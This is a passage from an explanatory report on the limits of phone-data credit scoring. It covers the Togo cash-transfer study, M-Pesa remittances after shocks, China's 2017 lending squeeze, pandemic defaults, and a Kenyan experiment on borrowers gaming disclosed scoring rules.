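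The money did change phone use. Recipients used their phones on more days (+0.064 standard deviations), had more contacts (+0.033) and made or received more calls (+0.021). *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) reports that 35% of the 824 features differed significantly between the groups, when chance alone would produce about 5%. So the cash affected the phone records, but the models could not use those changes to estimate correctly how people were doing.

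The researchers left mobile money out of their main analysis because Novissi paid people through it. Without those data, a model predicting who had received cash had an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing, but adding them raised it to 0.998. A lender that reads M-Pesa messages would have spotted the payments but not known what they meant for the household, since a deposit of $15 could be wages, a gift from a sister or a loan from a competitor.

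### Why weak predictions hide real effects

The near-zero results follow almost mechanically from how little the phone data explained. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, work out the general problem for satellite images, phone records and similar data. Take a single phone measure r. Suppose that one extra unit of food security raises r by c units, and that the model adds b units of predicted food security for every unit of r. A programme whose true effect is τ then has a predicted effect of

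b × c × τ

If b and c come from the same population, b × c equals R², the share of the variation in food security that r explains. With an R² of 0.008, a true effect of 0.064 shrinks to 0.0005. The figures in the Togo table appear to use predictions rescaled to a standard deviation of one, so the shrunken effect must be divided by the square root of R², which gives about 0.006. This is close to the reported estimate of 0.005, which is less than half its standard error of 0.013. The models could not tell well-fed people from hungry ones, so comparing the study's two groups was unlikely to show an effect.

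Better predictions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rambachan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that paid farmers not to burn crop residue. Using a satellite-based measure, they estimated that burning fell by 7.9 percentage points, and correcting for the shrinkage raised the estimate to 14.8. The bias only made the effect look smaller here, but when the relationships are not straight lines, the predicted effect can be too large or have the wrong sign.

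### Levels and changes

Phone data explained little about food security, although similar methods predict poverty fairly well in national samples. Those predictions are weaker within poorer groups. Nationally, phone-based predictions of wealth or consumption have correlated with survey measures at 0.68 in Rwanda and 0.46 in Togo. In Togo's 100 poorest cantons, the correlation with the proxy means test was 0.38, and it was lower still among people who qualified for Novissi.

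Part of the decline comes from comparing similar people. It is easier to tell a civil servant in Lomé from a farmer in the north than to tell two poor farmers apart, and the programme had admitted people because their phone use resembled that of the very poor. But this similarity can't explain all of the decline, because the models still predicted the proxy means test far better than food security within the same groups of people.

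Aiken and colleagues tested whether noisy survey answers explained the models' failure. The models also failed to predict who had been paid, which the researchers knew without error, unless they included mobile money data. Geography is a more promising explanation. The towers that people call through are among the most important features in phone-based poverty models, and poverty clusters by place. For the proxy means test, the variance between cantons was 8 to 15 times the variance within them. For food security and the other measures of hardship, it was at most about twice as large. A model can therefore predict poverty well partly from where people live, but their location doesn't change when their hardship does, such as when a child falls ill.

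This is the difference between levels, which compare a household with others, and changes, which compare it with itself a few months earlier. Owning a smartphone, buying large data bundles and living near a town all indicate a household's level, and these move slowly. A credit score needs to measure both accurately. The level helps to identify who is generally a good borrower, but whether a household repays this month's loan also depends on what has just happened to it.

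The researchers tried several ways to make the models more sensitive to recent events. They used only two weeks of phone records instead of six months, in case the effects of the money faded quickly. They also replaced each feature with its change since before the programme. Neither helped, and the models using changes never explained more than 3.6% of the variation in any outcome. But those models were still predicting people's circumstances in May 2021, not how much those circumstances had changed. Testing directly whether changes in phone use predict changes in hardship would require interviewing the same people more than once.

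The models also became less accurate over time. The poverty model trained in September 2020 explained 3.0% of the variation in the proxy means test the following May, compared with 4.9% for the model trained on the May survey. This decline is a much smaller problem than the failure on food security.

### What the trial can and cannot tell a lender

The payments were only about $15 a month, and a hospital bill or a failed harvest can be many times larger. Aiken and colleagues point to an earlier programme in Kenya that paid households between $404 and $1,525, adjusted for local prices, and raised food security by 0.26 standard deviations. Effects of that size might be visible in phone records. The researchers also cite preliminary results from a cash programme in Haiti, which were again too noisy to show an effect on food security.

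Losing income may also affect phone use differently from gaining it. Someone with an extra $15 might make a few more calls, while someone who has lost a job might stop buying airtime altogether, which would be easy to detect. The participants were also uniformly poor, and a lender in Nairobi would find it easier to rank its applicants because they range from street traders to salaried clerks. Finally, the models predicted survey answers, and repayment may be easier or harder to predict.

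In one respect, however, lending is the harder task, because a lender has to judge one applicant at a time. The researchers needed only the average difference between two groups of more than 20,000 people each, so individual errors could cancel out.

*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, offers a partial remedy. The researchers combined the predictions with outcome data collected after the transfers, which brought the estimated effects close to those from the survey. Such corrections usually check predictions against real answers from a sample of each group. If the model underestimates recipients' food security by 0.05 on average and is right on average about everyone else, the researchers add 0.05 to the recipients' figure.

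Such a correction relies mostly on the survey, because predictions that explain less than 1% of the variation can hardly make the estimate more precise. A lender could not replace the survey by collecting more phone records, but it could ask a sample of borrowers how they are coping some weeks after the loan, as researchers have done by phone in trials of digital credit.

### Money that arrives because of a shock

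In Togo the phone-based estimates mostly stayed near zero. Records that moved in the wrong direction would be worse for a lender, and there is good evidence that some do, because people in trouble receive money and calls from those who want to help.

The best evidence on money comes from Kenya. Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, interviewed 2,282 households twice between late 2008 and early 2010, while M-Pesa was spreading. Bad shocks were common. In the first round, 50% of households reported one in the previous six months, and 57% did in the second. Illness alone had affected 24% of households in the first round and 40% in the second.

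Jack and Suri compared how shocks affected consumption in households with and without an M-Pesa user. Consumption per person fell by 7% to 10% in households without a user, while the drop in households with one was small and generally indistinguishable from zero. The main reason was remittances from relatives and friends. After a shock, households with M-Pesa were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive remittances, and they received them from a wider range of people. The remittances they received over six months averaged 6% to 10% of a year's consumption.

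People who adopt M-Pesa tend to be richer and better educated, so they might have coped better even without it. Jack and Suri therefore also compared households by how close they lived to M-Pesa agents, the shopkeepers who swap cash for electronic money. The number of agents grew about fourfold between the two rounds, and the company did not choose locations by how well local people coped with shocks. Households with good access to agents again kept up their consumption better, so it is reasonable to believe that M-Pesa itself made a difference.

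This was very good for Kenyan households, but it makes their accounts harder to interpret. It suggests that George, the farmer and carpenter whose inflows rose while his wife was dying, was not unusual.

Rwandan phone records show something similar after a disaster. *Airtime Transfers and Mobile Communications* (Blumenstock, Eagle and Fafchamps, 2015) uses four years of data from the country's dominant phone company, which let customers send each other airtime for free. In 2008 an earthquake near Lake Kivu killed 43 people and injured 1,090. The researchers used the towers that carried people's calls to identify who was near the epicentre. They then compared the airtime and calls these people received that day with what they normally received and with what people elsewhere received.

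The extra airtime came to about $84 in total, partly because only 1,400 people in the region had ever used the transfer service. That was far too little to affect anyone's finances. People across Rwanda spent about 200 times as much, an extra $16,959, on calls to the affected area. Under Rwandan pricing the caller paid for everything, so a household with a collapsed wall could have had its busiest day on the phone without spending anything.

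Calls went up in Togo when people received cash and in Rwanda when an earthquake hit them, so a model that has only the number of calls can't distinguish between the two events.

Blumenstock and colleagues also found that wealthier people received more airtime from others in normal times, and that their advantage grew after the earthquake. Most transfers were between people with a history of doing each other favours. When people are compared with one another, receiving transfers may therefore be a sign of wealth and good connections, which would justify a higher score. But a sudden rise in the transfers one person receives may be a sign of trouble, and a model trained mostly on comparisons between people will tend to give that person a higher score.

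### A model of a proxy that moves the wrong way

The higher score could be correct if relatives make up the whole loss, because the household can then repay as before. Jack and Suri's results on consumption give this some support, but a household can keep up its consumption and still have less money to repay a loan. For example, a family with a hospital bill of KSh 15,000 might receive KSh 5,000 from relatives and go on eating normally by selling a goat and emptying their savings. They would have KSh 10,000 less with which to repay a loan, while their phone records would show KSh 5,000 more coming in.

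A small model shows what this does to a score. Let y be a household's capacity to repay and x its recorded inflow, both in units of KSh 10,000:

y = θ − s

x = θ + 0.5s

θ (theta) is the household's lasting means and s is the shock. The two are independent and centred on zero, so a positive θ means the household has more than average and a negative s means a lucky month. The family with the hospital bill has s = 1.

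Suppose that θ has a variance of 1 and s a variance of 0.1, so that lasting differences between households matter much more than shocks. A lender fits the best straight line for predicting y from x. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.95 / 1.025 = 0.93

The R² is 0.95² / (1.025 × 1.1), or 0.80. Most lenders would be very pleased with a score that explained 80% of the variation in capacity to repay. But when the hospital bill arrives, the family loses 1 unit of capacity while its recorded inflow rises by 0.5 and its score by 0.46. Retraining on more data of the same kind won't help, because 0.93 is already the best slope for the whole population. The error is confined to the few households in serious trouble, so an average measure of accuracy hardly reflects it.

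Suppose a common shock, such as a drought that ruins some families and spares others, raises the variance of s to 1. The covariance falls to 0.5, and the R² of x for y becomes 0.5² / (1.25 × 2), or 0.10. If the variance of s passed 2, the covariance would turn negative, and households with higher inflows would on average be less able to repay. A real drought would also raise the average of s above zero. If that average rose to 1, the lender's scores would rise by 0.46 on average while capacity fell by 1.

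These results depend on the assumption that recorded inflows rise after a shock. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Recorded inflow after a shock | R² in an ordinary period | R² in the common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (x = θ + 0.5s) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Stays the same (x = θ) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Falls (x = θ − 0.5s) | 0.98 | 0.90 |

All three scores look excellent in an ordinary period, but only the third still works well when shocks become large. Which row describes a real borrower probably depends on how her income reaches her. If a trader's customers pay in cash, few of her sales appear on her phone even before she falls ill, so money from relatives may make up most of the record. If her customers pay by M-Pesa, illness also cuts her recorded sales, and her total inflow could easily fall. In a crisis that also hits the relatives, they may stop sending money, which would move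 people from the first row to the second. The Rwandan transfers could come from over 100 kilometres away, where the earthquake had no effect, but a pandemic leaves few relatives unaffected.

In the model, a lender that could separate gifts (0.5s) from other inflows (θ) could fix this by subtracting twice the gifts from the other inflows, which recovers y exactly. Separating them is much harder in real data, because a brother's help with a clinic bill and a customer's payment for tomatoes may both appear as a transfer from one phone number to another. Even if the lender could separate them perfectly, it would then be marking people down for getting help from their families.

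All of this is a model that uses no lender's data, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. There is little direct evidence from loan books. Jack and Suri measured remittances through interviews and did not observe credit scores, and neither the Rwandan study nor the Togo trial includes loans. A lender could test the idea with its existing records by finding borrowers whose payments to hospitals or pharmacies suddenly increased, then checking whether their scores rose that month and how many later repaid.

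## China, 2017: credit scores tested in a lending squeeze

The previous section's model shows how a score could look excellent in ordinary times and fail in a shock that hits many borrowers at once, but its numbers are invented. The best evidence from real loans is more encouraging. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, followed 343,976 personal loans from a large Chinese online lender through a sudden tightening of credit. All the models they tested became less accurate, but the lender's machine-learning score held up better than the simpler alternatives.

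The anonymous lender made the loans between May and September 2017, and the researchers had repayment records up to October 2018. About 80% of the loans ran for a year or less. Borrowers defaulted on 22% of the loans, and the average loss across all loans was 13% of the amount lent.

### The score and its rivals

The company built its score with a decision-tree method. It started with 300 variables and kept 20, partly to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the training data. Thirteen were things a bank would know, such as card spending, missed card payments, salary deposits and the length of the customer's credit history. The other seven covered gender, phone calls, and purchases and defaults on the shopping site Taobao.

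Gambacorta and colleagues compared three logistic regressions, all with constants for the month and the province. The first added only the company's finished score, the second added the 13 bank variables, and the third added all 20 variables. The gap between the second and third shows how much the phone and shopping data add. The gap between the third and first shows how much the company gained by combining the same variables in its own way.

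| Model | AUC, whole period | Median predicted risk of those who defaulted, Oct–Nov 2017 | Change in that median, Dec 2017–Jan 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's score | 0.639 | 25.5% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Bank data | 0.594 | 24.0% | −0.4 points |
| Bank, phone and shopping data | 0.607 | 24.5% | −0.6 points |

Over the whole period, the phone and shopping data added only 0.013 to the AUC, while the company's method added 0.032. Some of the 0.013 came from the borrower's gender. When the researchers counted gender as part of the bank's data instead, the difference between the two regressions became less evident.

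The comparison was somewhat unfair to the company's score. The researchers fitted the weights in the other two regressions to the same loans they then ranked, whereas the company had built its score beforehand. The company had also used the score to decide whom to accept, so the worst-scoring applicants never entered the data. But the company had more loans to train on, and its engineers' experience in choosing weights and variables may account for part of the gain. An AUC of 0.64 is modest, and close to what the South American telecom's models achieved on later customers.

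### The rule change of November 2017

On 17 November 2017 China's central bank published draft rules to curb shadow banking, which is lending outside the ordinary banking system. The rules, which few people had expected, stopped financial institutions from using pooled investment products to fund online lenders and capped the annual cost of a loan at 36%. Lenders stopped renewing credit for risky borrowers, and many small business owners who had relied on renewals defaulted. At the company in the study, the default rate rose by 3 percentage points by the end of December, then returned to its old level over about a year.

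Deliberate nonpayment probably wasn't the main cause of the rise in defaults. Some borrowers might have stopped paying on purpose, especially those whose interest rate was above the new cap, but default rose and fell in much the same way among borrowers whose rate was below it.

Gambacorta and colleagues calculated each model's AUC month by month. They published the results in a chart with no table, and its scale runs only from 0.53 to 0.65. Before the rule change, the company's score and the regression with all 20 variables were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the bank data alone. All three AUCs fell after the change, and the company's score then did better than the other two.

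To check whether that result depended on when they fitted the regressions, the researchers refitted them on 10,000 of the company's customers from 2015 and 2016 and applied the resulting weights to the 2017 loans. This time the company's score outperformed the 20-variable regression even in normal months, and the gap widened significantly after the shock.

They also compared borrowers who defaulted, from the two months around the announcement and the two months after. If a model has become worse at spotting risky people, those who default will have lower predicted risks than before. The table shows that this happened with both regressions, but not detectably with the company's score. The declines are statistically clear but tiny, at about half a percentage point. This test favors the company's score, but it also suggests that the simpler models got only slightly worse.

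The researchers suggest, as "one possible reason", that machine learning captures relationships that are not straight lines. For example, a high card limit might be a good sign in someone with a salary and a bad sign in someone who pays old debts with new ones. A plain regression gives the limit one weight for everyone, which may be good enough until refinancing stops. Their breakdown of the score's lead over the bank data is consistent with this. Most of the lead came from the phone and shopping data before the shock, but the company's method became particularly important after it. They did not identify which relationships mattered, so the explanation is still a guess.

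### What the squeeze did not test

The company scored these borrowers before the shock, as all the loans were at least six weeks old when the rules changed. The study therefore shows that calls and purchases from a normal summer still helped to predict who would default during the squeeze that winter. It did not test scores based on records from the crisis itself, which may include gifts from relatives. A lender that keeps lending through a crisis has to use such records.

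The kind of shock also matters. These borrowers had credit cards, with an average limit of RMB 41,063 (roughly $6,000), and the rule change first affected their access to new loans, not their wages or harvests. Missed card payments are a good clue to who depends on refinancing and will be in trouble when it stops, but a drought hurts people who live where it didn't rain, whatever their past card payments.

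The company changed its scoring rules in October 2017, which is one reason the researchers left out that month's loans. After the announcement, it also raised the minimum score for new borrowers. The old cut-off evidently no longer worked, even if the old ranking did. Neither of the researchers' tests would have revealed this, since neither measures calibration.

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found a similar pattern in the United States during the recession of 2007 to 2009. The standard credit score predicted default less well than before, while a deep-learning model's performance remained stable. But at the height of the recession, actual default rates were somewhat higher than the model predicted.

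### Small traders in the same squeeze

The rule change also affected MYbank, an online bank affiliated with the shopping company Alibaba. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.8 million MYbank loans to people who sell on Alibaba's sites. These borrowers resembled a Nairobi trader more than the card holders did. Almost all ran very small businesses, and only 7.5% had ever borrowed from a traditional bank.

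A random forest using all of MYbank's data had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.72 for a conventional scorecard using traditional data. The difference in AUC was 0.11 in October and November 2017 and 0.14 in the next two months. Huang and colleagues report only the differences for these periods, so both models may have become less accurate, as they did in the other study.

The squeeze was mild for MYbank, whose share of bad loans rose only from 1.23% to 1.3%. Its borrowers also had a strong reason to keep paying, because a default would quickly damage their reputation and business on the platform where they made their sales, whereas a vegetable seller who defaults on a phone loan can still sell vegetables. The result is also not a fully independent confirmation, because two of the researchers worked on both studies. A third worked for Ant Group, MYbank's parent company, although the paper states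 that Ant had no influence on the analysis.

### The pandemic in China

Online lenders did much worse in the pandemic, which was a harder test because it cut incomes directly. Bao and Huang (2021), in *Shadow Banking in a Crisis*, compared loans from three leading Chinese online lenders with loans from a state-owned bank between July 2019 and June 2020. Before the outbreak, 2% to 5% of borrowers at both kinds of lender were behind on payments. Five months after it, the figure was above 20% for the online lenders and still 4% for the bank.

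Lenders usually charge more to people they consider risky, so interest rates roughly show how well they ranked borrowers. Before the outbreak, the rate predicted well who would fall behind on either kind of loan. Afterwards it no longer predicted this for the online loans. The online lenders had expanded to new and poorer customers, but Bao and Huang found that first-time borrowers could not fully explain the rise in late payment. People who had both kinds of loan paid the bank first, so an online lender's score may have correctly identified who had money and still failed to predict who would use it to repay that lender.

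The study uses interest rates rather than credit scores, and the lenders' own models might have done better. Even so, it is serious evidence against the results from 2017.

### Phone-based lenders in 2020

Public evidence on phone-based lenders elsewhere is scarce. No such lender in Kenya, India or Mexico appears to have published its model's AUC from before and after March 2020. In Kenya, Gine, Mazer and Putman planned to work with the digital lenders' association to measure the pandemic's effect on repayment (*Understanding the Effects of Digital Credit Information Sharing in Kenya*). *PDx* (2025), a paper on running credit models in production, still lists the decline of such models over time among the subjects that need more research. The available evidence is mostly default and lending figures, often from the lenders themselves.

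In Kenya the share of digital loans that were overdue rose from 18% in March 2020 to 23% in April, according to BloombergQuint's *Virus Swells Kenya Digital Loans Default Rate to 23% in April*. A fall in new lending could explain the rise, because turnover fell by about a third at the same time. With 18 of every 100 loans overdue in March, a drop in the other loans from 82 to 60 would raise the overdue share to 23% without any new defaults. Non-bank lenders had the most bad loans. At NCBA, the bank behind M-Shwari, the share of bad digital loans stayed at about 3% through March, though its digital director reported signs of strain after that.

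The chair of the digital lenders' association told Kenyans.co.ke that members' lending fell from KSh 4 billion to KSh 2 billion in 2020. He blamed new government rules, so the effect of the pandemic alone is unclear.

*Inside Microlender Tala's Big Bet On Global Expansion* (Kauflin, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single lender, Tala, which lends in Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines. It reports that 10% of Tala's customers had historically failed to repay and that this rate tripled in the second quarter of 2020. If a lender loses the whole loan on every default, it needs a fee of 11% to break even when 10% of borrowers default, and 43% when 30% do. Tala cut its monthly lending from $80 million to $3 million.

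A lender that trusted its ranking of borrowers could have kept lending to the safest ones. In Kenya, Tala held back loans even from people who had just repaid, according to Nairobi News' *Covid-19*. Tala may have stopped trusting its scores, but its founder also feared it would be unable to repay its own creditors, and a company with that fear will hoard cash whatever its model predicts. Tala (2021) reports giving more than 38,000 customers extensions or discounts. A loan with a new due date may never count as a default, so even Tala's internal records from that year would be hard to use as a test of its scores.

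Other lenders reported less damage. Branch told BusinessDay that its default rate rose only slightly and that it had stopped lending to first-time borrowers in all its markets. TechCabal's *Branch MD, Dayo Ademola, talks digital banking ambitions in Nigeria* (2022) describes a temporary halt to lending in Nigeria. Either way, a low default rate among the customers Branch kept isn't evidence that its model still worked for new ones. PayJoy, which finances phones, writes in *A Covid-19 Vaccine (for Lenders)* that tighter credit rules reduced its approvals by only about 5%.

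Tala has since rebuilt its model, but by September 2025 it had introduced the new version only in Mexico. Approvals there rose from about 40% of applicants to as much as 80%, while defaults fell among people with similar credit profiles. The new model relies more on how people use the app, their education and their other debts, partly because Google could cut off access to Android phone data. The model has not yet been used during a shock like the one in 2020.

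### Repayment records from a lockdown

Behavioural scoring relies mainly on repayment histories, and lenders that don't use phone scores provide better figures on what happens to those histories when a shock hits many borrowers at once. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When a Crisis Hits, How Should Lenders Adapt?* (2022) covers more than 68,000 loans from six Kenyan microfinance lenders. The share of accounts that were late rose from 9% before the pandemic to 36% at its peak, and some of the late borrowers had not missed a payment in several years.

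Kadiyala and Ascioglu (2022) found that default at one Indian microfinance lender reached 95% in April 2020, under full lockdown, but was below 6% by December. Lost income seems to have been a cause. CGAP, a financial inclusion research group, reports that 62% of the customers reached in an April survey by Ujjivan, another Indian microlender, had no income at the time.

Default labels from that April contain almost no information about individual borrowers, because nearly everyone defaulted and most soon resumed paying. If a lender keeps these loans when it later retrains its model, people whose payments happened to fall due in the lockdown will look like bad customers. If it drops them, it may lose its only record of how its borrowers fare in a shock that hits them all at once.

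## A Kenyan field experiment: what people do when they know the scoring rule

A credit squeeze or a pandemic forces borrowers to change their behaviour, but they can also change it on purpose to get a better score, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. To measure the effect on prediction errors, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid 1,557 people in Nairobi according to how they used their phones. Disclosing ordinary scoring rules increased their errors by 23%. Disclosed rules that anticipated people's responses had errors only 9.3% larger than those of the secret ordinary rules.

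Many people know the second figure as 8%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The researchers have since added more outcomes and corrected some of their estimates. They also changed the title, first to *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and then to one that replaces "proof" with the more modest "robust".

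### The price of changing one behaviour

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a behavioural research organisation in Nairobi, and built an app that collected data much as a loan app does. It recorded over 1,000 features of people's calls, texts, app use, movements and battery levels. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid rewards by mobile money, which people did not have to repay. The researchers describe the average weekly payout as similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, which they put at $4.80, but Robinson and colleagues give a far higher average for M-Shwari.

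The first stage ran for most of the second half of 2019. Each Wednesday the app invited participants to accept a challenge before showing them what it was, so that its content couldn't affect who took part. In some weeks people received a small fixed payment for doing nothing special, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, for example KSh 12 for every incoming call, up to KSh 250. It chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and sometimes deducted money instead of paying it.

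The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. The last column of the table gives the weekly change these estimates imply for a reward of one US cent (then about one shilling) per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
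| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Number of different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, and friends usually text back. Calls cost more, and receiving them depends on other people. Patterns were harder to change than totals. People could easily send more texts, but they hardly changed how much their texting varied from day to day. Average battery level was one of the better predictors, but it was also easy to change, since anyone near a socket can keep a phone charged.

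The estimates for single behaviours are imprecise. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text raised the number sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1. Taken together, though, the results leave little doubt that people responded to the rewards, sometimes indirectly. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, probably to ask friends to ring them.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who described their own technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier, so most of the difference came from things the researchers hadn't measured.

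### Choosing weights for the behaviour that follows

The researchers' method starts from a simple model of a participant's choice. Suppose that a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, that a person's natural level is n, and that moving to another level x costs

½c(x − n)²

The cost is quadratic, so twice the change costs four times as much. The person chooses x to maximise βx minus this cost. At the best choice, one more unit costs exactly what it earns, so c(x − n) = β, and therefore

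x = n + β/c

Doubling the weight on a behaviour (β) doubles the response, and doubling the cost (c) halves it. The researchers multiply β/c by a number for each person's ability to game the score.

An ordinary regression finds the weights that best predict the target y from natural behaviour n. The robust method finds the weights that best predict y from n + β/c, which is how people behave once they know the weights. Each weight therefore affects the score both directly and by changing what people do to raise it.

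Suppose the right loan for a customer depends on two features, her number of texts (x₁) and her number of regular contacts (x₂):

y = 1.5x₁ + x₂

Both features are measured relative to their averages, have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Texts are the better predictor, but half the customers can change theirs at a cost of c = 1. The other half can't change their texts, and nobody can change their number of regular contacts. Whether a customer can fake texts is unrelated to the loan they should get.

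An ordinary regression gives weights of 1.5 and 1 and makes no errors at first. Once customers learn the rule, the half who can fake their texts raise them by 1.5, which raises their scores by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The average squared error becomes 2.25² / 2, or about 2.53.

Now let the lender choose another weight β for texts. Those who can fake will gain β² each. The lender can lower everyone's score by the average gain, β²/2, but that leaves the fakers β²/2 too high and everyone else β²/2 too low. The average squared error is

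(1.5 − β)² + (β²/2)²

The first term is the information the lender loses by giving texts too little weight. The second is the error from faking. Their sum is smallest at β = 1, where each term is 0.25.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on contacts | Error before people respond | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Leave texts out | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
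| Robust | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The obvious remedy, leaving out the feature that people can fake, is barely better here than doing nothing, because even faked texts carry useful information. Faking reduces accuracy because people differ in their ability to do it. If everybody could fake equally well, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no accuracy, though customers would still send extra texts just to avoid falling behind.

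Companies usually respond by retraining the model on the new behaviour. That works quite well in this example. If customers respond fully each time, the weight on texts settles at 1.13 and the error at 0.55. But the weights don't always settle. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly retraining can go, the weight on the easiest feature to fake kept swinging between about 3 and 0. Each new rule predicted well on its training data, then failed when people responded to it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining came close to the robust method, but further rounds made the predictions worse again. A lender would also have to risk money on real loans in each round.

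### Acting like a high earner

The second stage ended in January 2020. The app now offered participants up to KSh 1,000 if it classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned people to ordinary or robust rules, each with at most three features. They told some people only what the app was predicting, while others saw the full formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn if they made more calls or sent fewer texts.

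The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542, but cut the penalty for sent texts to 0.107. It dropped texts received and put a small penalty on evening texts, which are slightly harder to change.

Among people who didn't know the rule, those trying to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though chance could explain both changes. Those who knew the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts, but these estimates are also imprecise. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people knew the rule, compared with 39% when they didn't.

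The researchers measured accuracy by the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true income, intelligence or other target. (This is the root mean squared error, which counts large gaps more heavily.)

| Rule | Typical error when secret | Typical error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. Among the disclosed rules, the robust ones had errors 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

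These figures are an uncertain guide to lending. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even before anyone gamed the ordinary income rule, paying everyone the same would have been only about 1% less accurate. The experiment is better evidence of how much error gaming adds than of how accurate a strong credit score would remain once people knew how it worked.

The choice of targets also helped the robust method. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured targets for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. Their original plan did not include this criterion. The chosen targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming.

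The model of behaviour was also only partly right. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64. People evidently exploited the ordinary rules much less than the model predicted, perhaps because they had only a week to try each one. Borrowers who deal with the same lender for years have more time to learn its rules.

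Few lenders would pay customers for months to learn how hard each behaviour is to change. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including specialists and online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates, whereas the 2020 version of the paper had reported 0.75. Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using the survey estimates cut the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the experimental ones. The survey estimates made no real difference for intelligence. A lender could start by asking its own staff which features they would fake.

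### Fraud checks and the 85% bureau score

Lenders usually keep their rules secret, but borrowers can learn them by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 from it in a day and disappeared. Some ordinary borrowers save in their mobile money accounts to get larger digital loans. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania by the research organisation FSD Kenya, this was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving there.

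The Kenyan bank that caps how far a busy account can raise a limit also protects itself by giving the bureau score 85% of the weight in the final score. The bank's own score makes up the other 15%, so if both scores run from 0 to 100, a customer who raises the bank's score from 40 to 80 adds only 6 points to the final score.

The low weight also discourages people from manipulating the feature. In the quadratic model, the response is proportional to the weight, and the gain in score is the response times the weight. Cutting a feature's weight to 15% of its former level therefore cuts the response to 15% and the gain to 0.15², or about 2%. A cap, by contrast, leaves the full reward in place until the customer reaches the limit and then removes it, so it stops extreme padding but not modest padding.

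The 85% weight means that the bank makes little use of the data that were supposed to help people without a credit history. A trader with five years of steady M-Pesa sales and no bureau record can show her reliability only through the remaining 15%, unless the bank has a separate rule for such customers. Borrowers can also improve a repayment record artificially. Mwesigwa and colleagues note that some borrowers refinance digital loans by borrowing elsewhere. The first lender then sees a loan repaid on time, although the borrower's total debt hasn't fallen.

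They also mention borrowers who change SIM cards to manage their debts. This gives lenders a good reason to check the handset as well as the phone number, as the start-up Moonshot does. But families share phones. A mother, her two grown sons and a lodger might each own a SIM card and put it in the household's only smartphone when they need a loan. A check that counts users per device would find four numbers on one handset, and a fraudster's phone might look the same.

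Even a fairly accurate check can flag mostly honest people if sharing is much more common than fraud. Suppose that among 1,000 handsets, fraudsters use 10 and families share 200. A check that catches every fraudster and wrongly flags one shared phone in ten would flag 30 handsets, 20 of them belonging to families. Moonshot's example, 20 applications in ten days under four numbers, is much harder to explain by sharing than four numbers alone. A lender can reduce the harm by counting applications over a short period and having a person review flagged cases before refusing anyone. If it refuses them without this review, it won't learn which of them would have repaid, so it will miss its mistakes because of selective labels.

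Sharing also makes the data less accurate, even when no fraud check is involved. If the sons use their mother's SIM card, their calls and payments count towards her score. When one son moves out, a lender may see a sudden change in what looks like her behaviour and suspect manipulation.

### Saving for the score

The experiment dealt with behaviours such as texting, which don't make a person richer or more intelligent. The model in the 2020 version explicitly leaves out changes that improve the outcome itself, such as studying for a test. Saving can be such a change. A trader who builds up KSh 5,000 to get a higher limit has that money to fall back on and is probably more likely to repay. If she instead sends the same KSh 1,000 back and forth between two accounts, she raises her turnover but not her ability to repay, and she may lose money in transfer fees.

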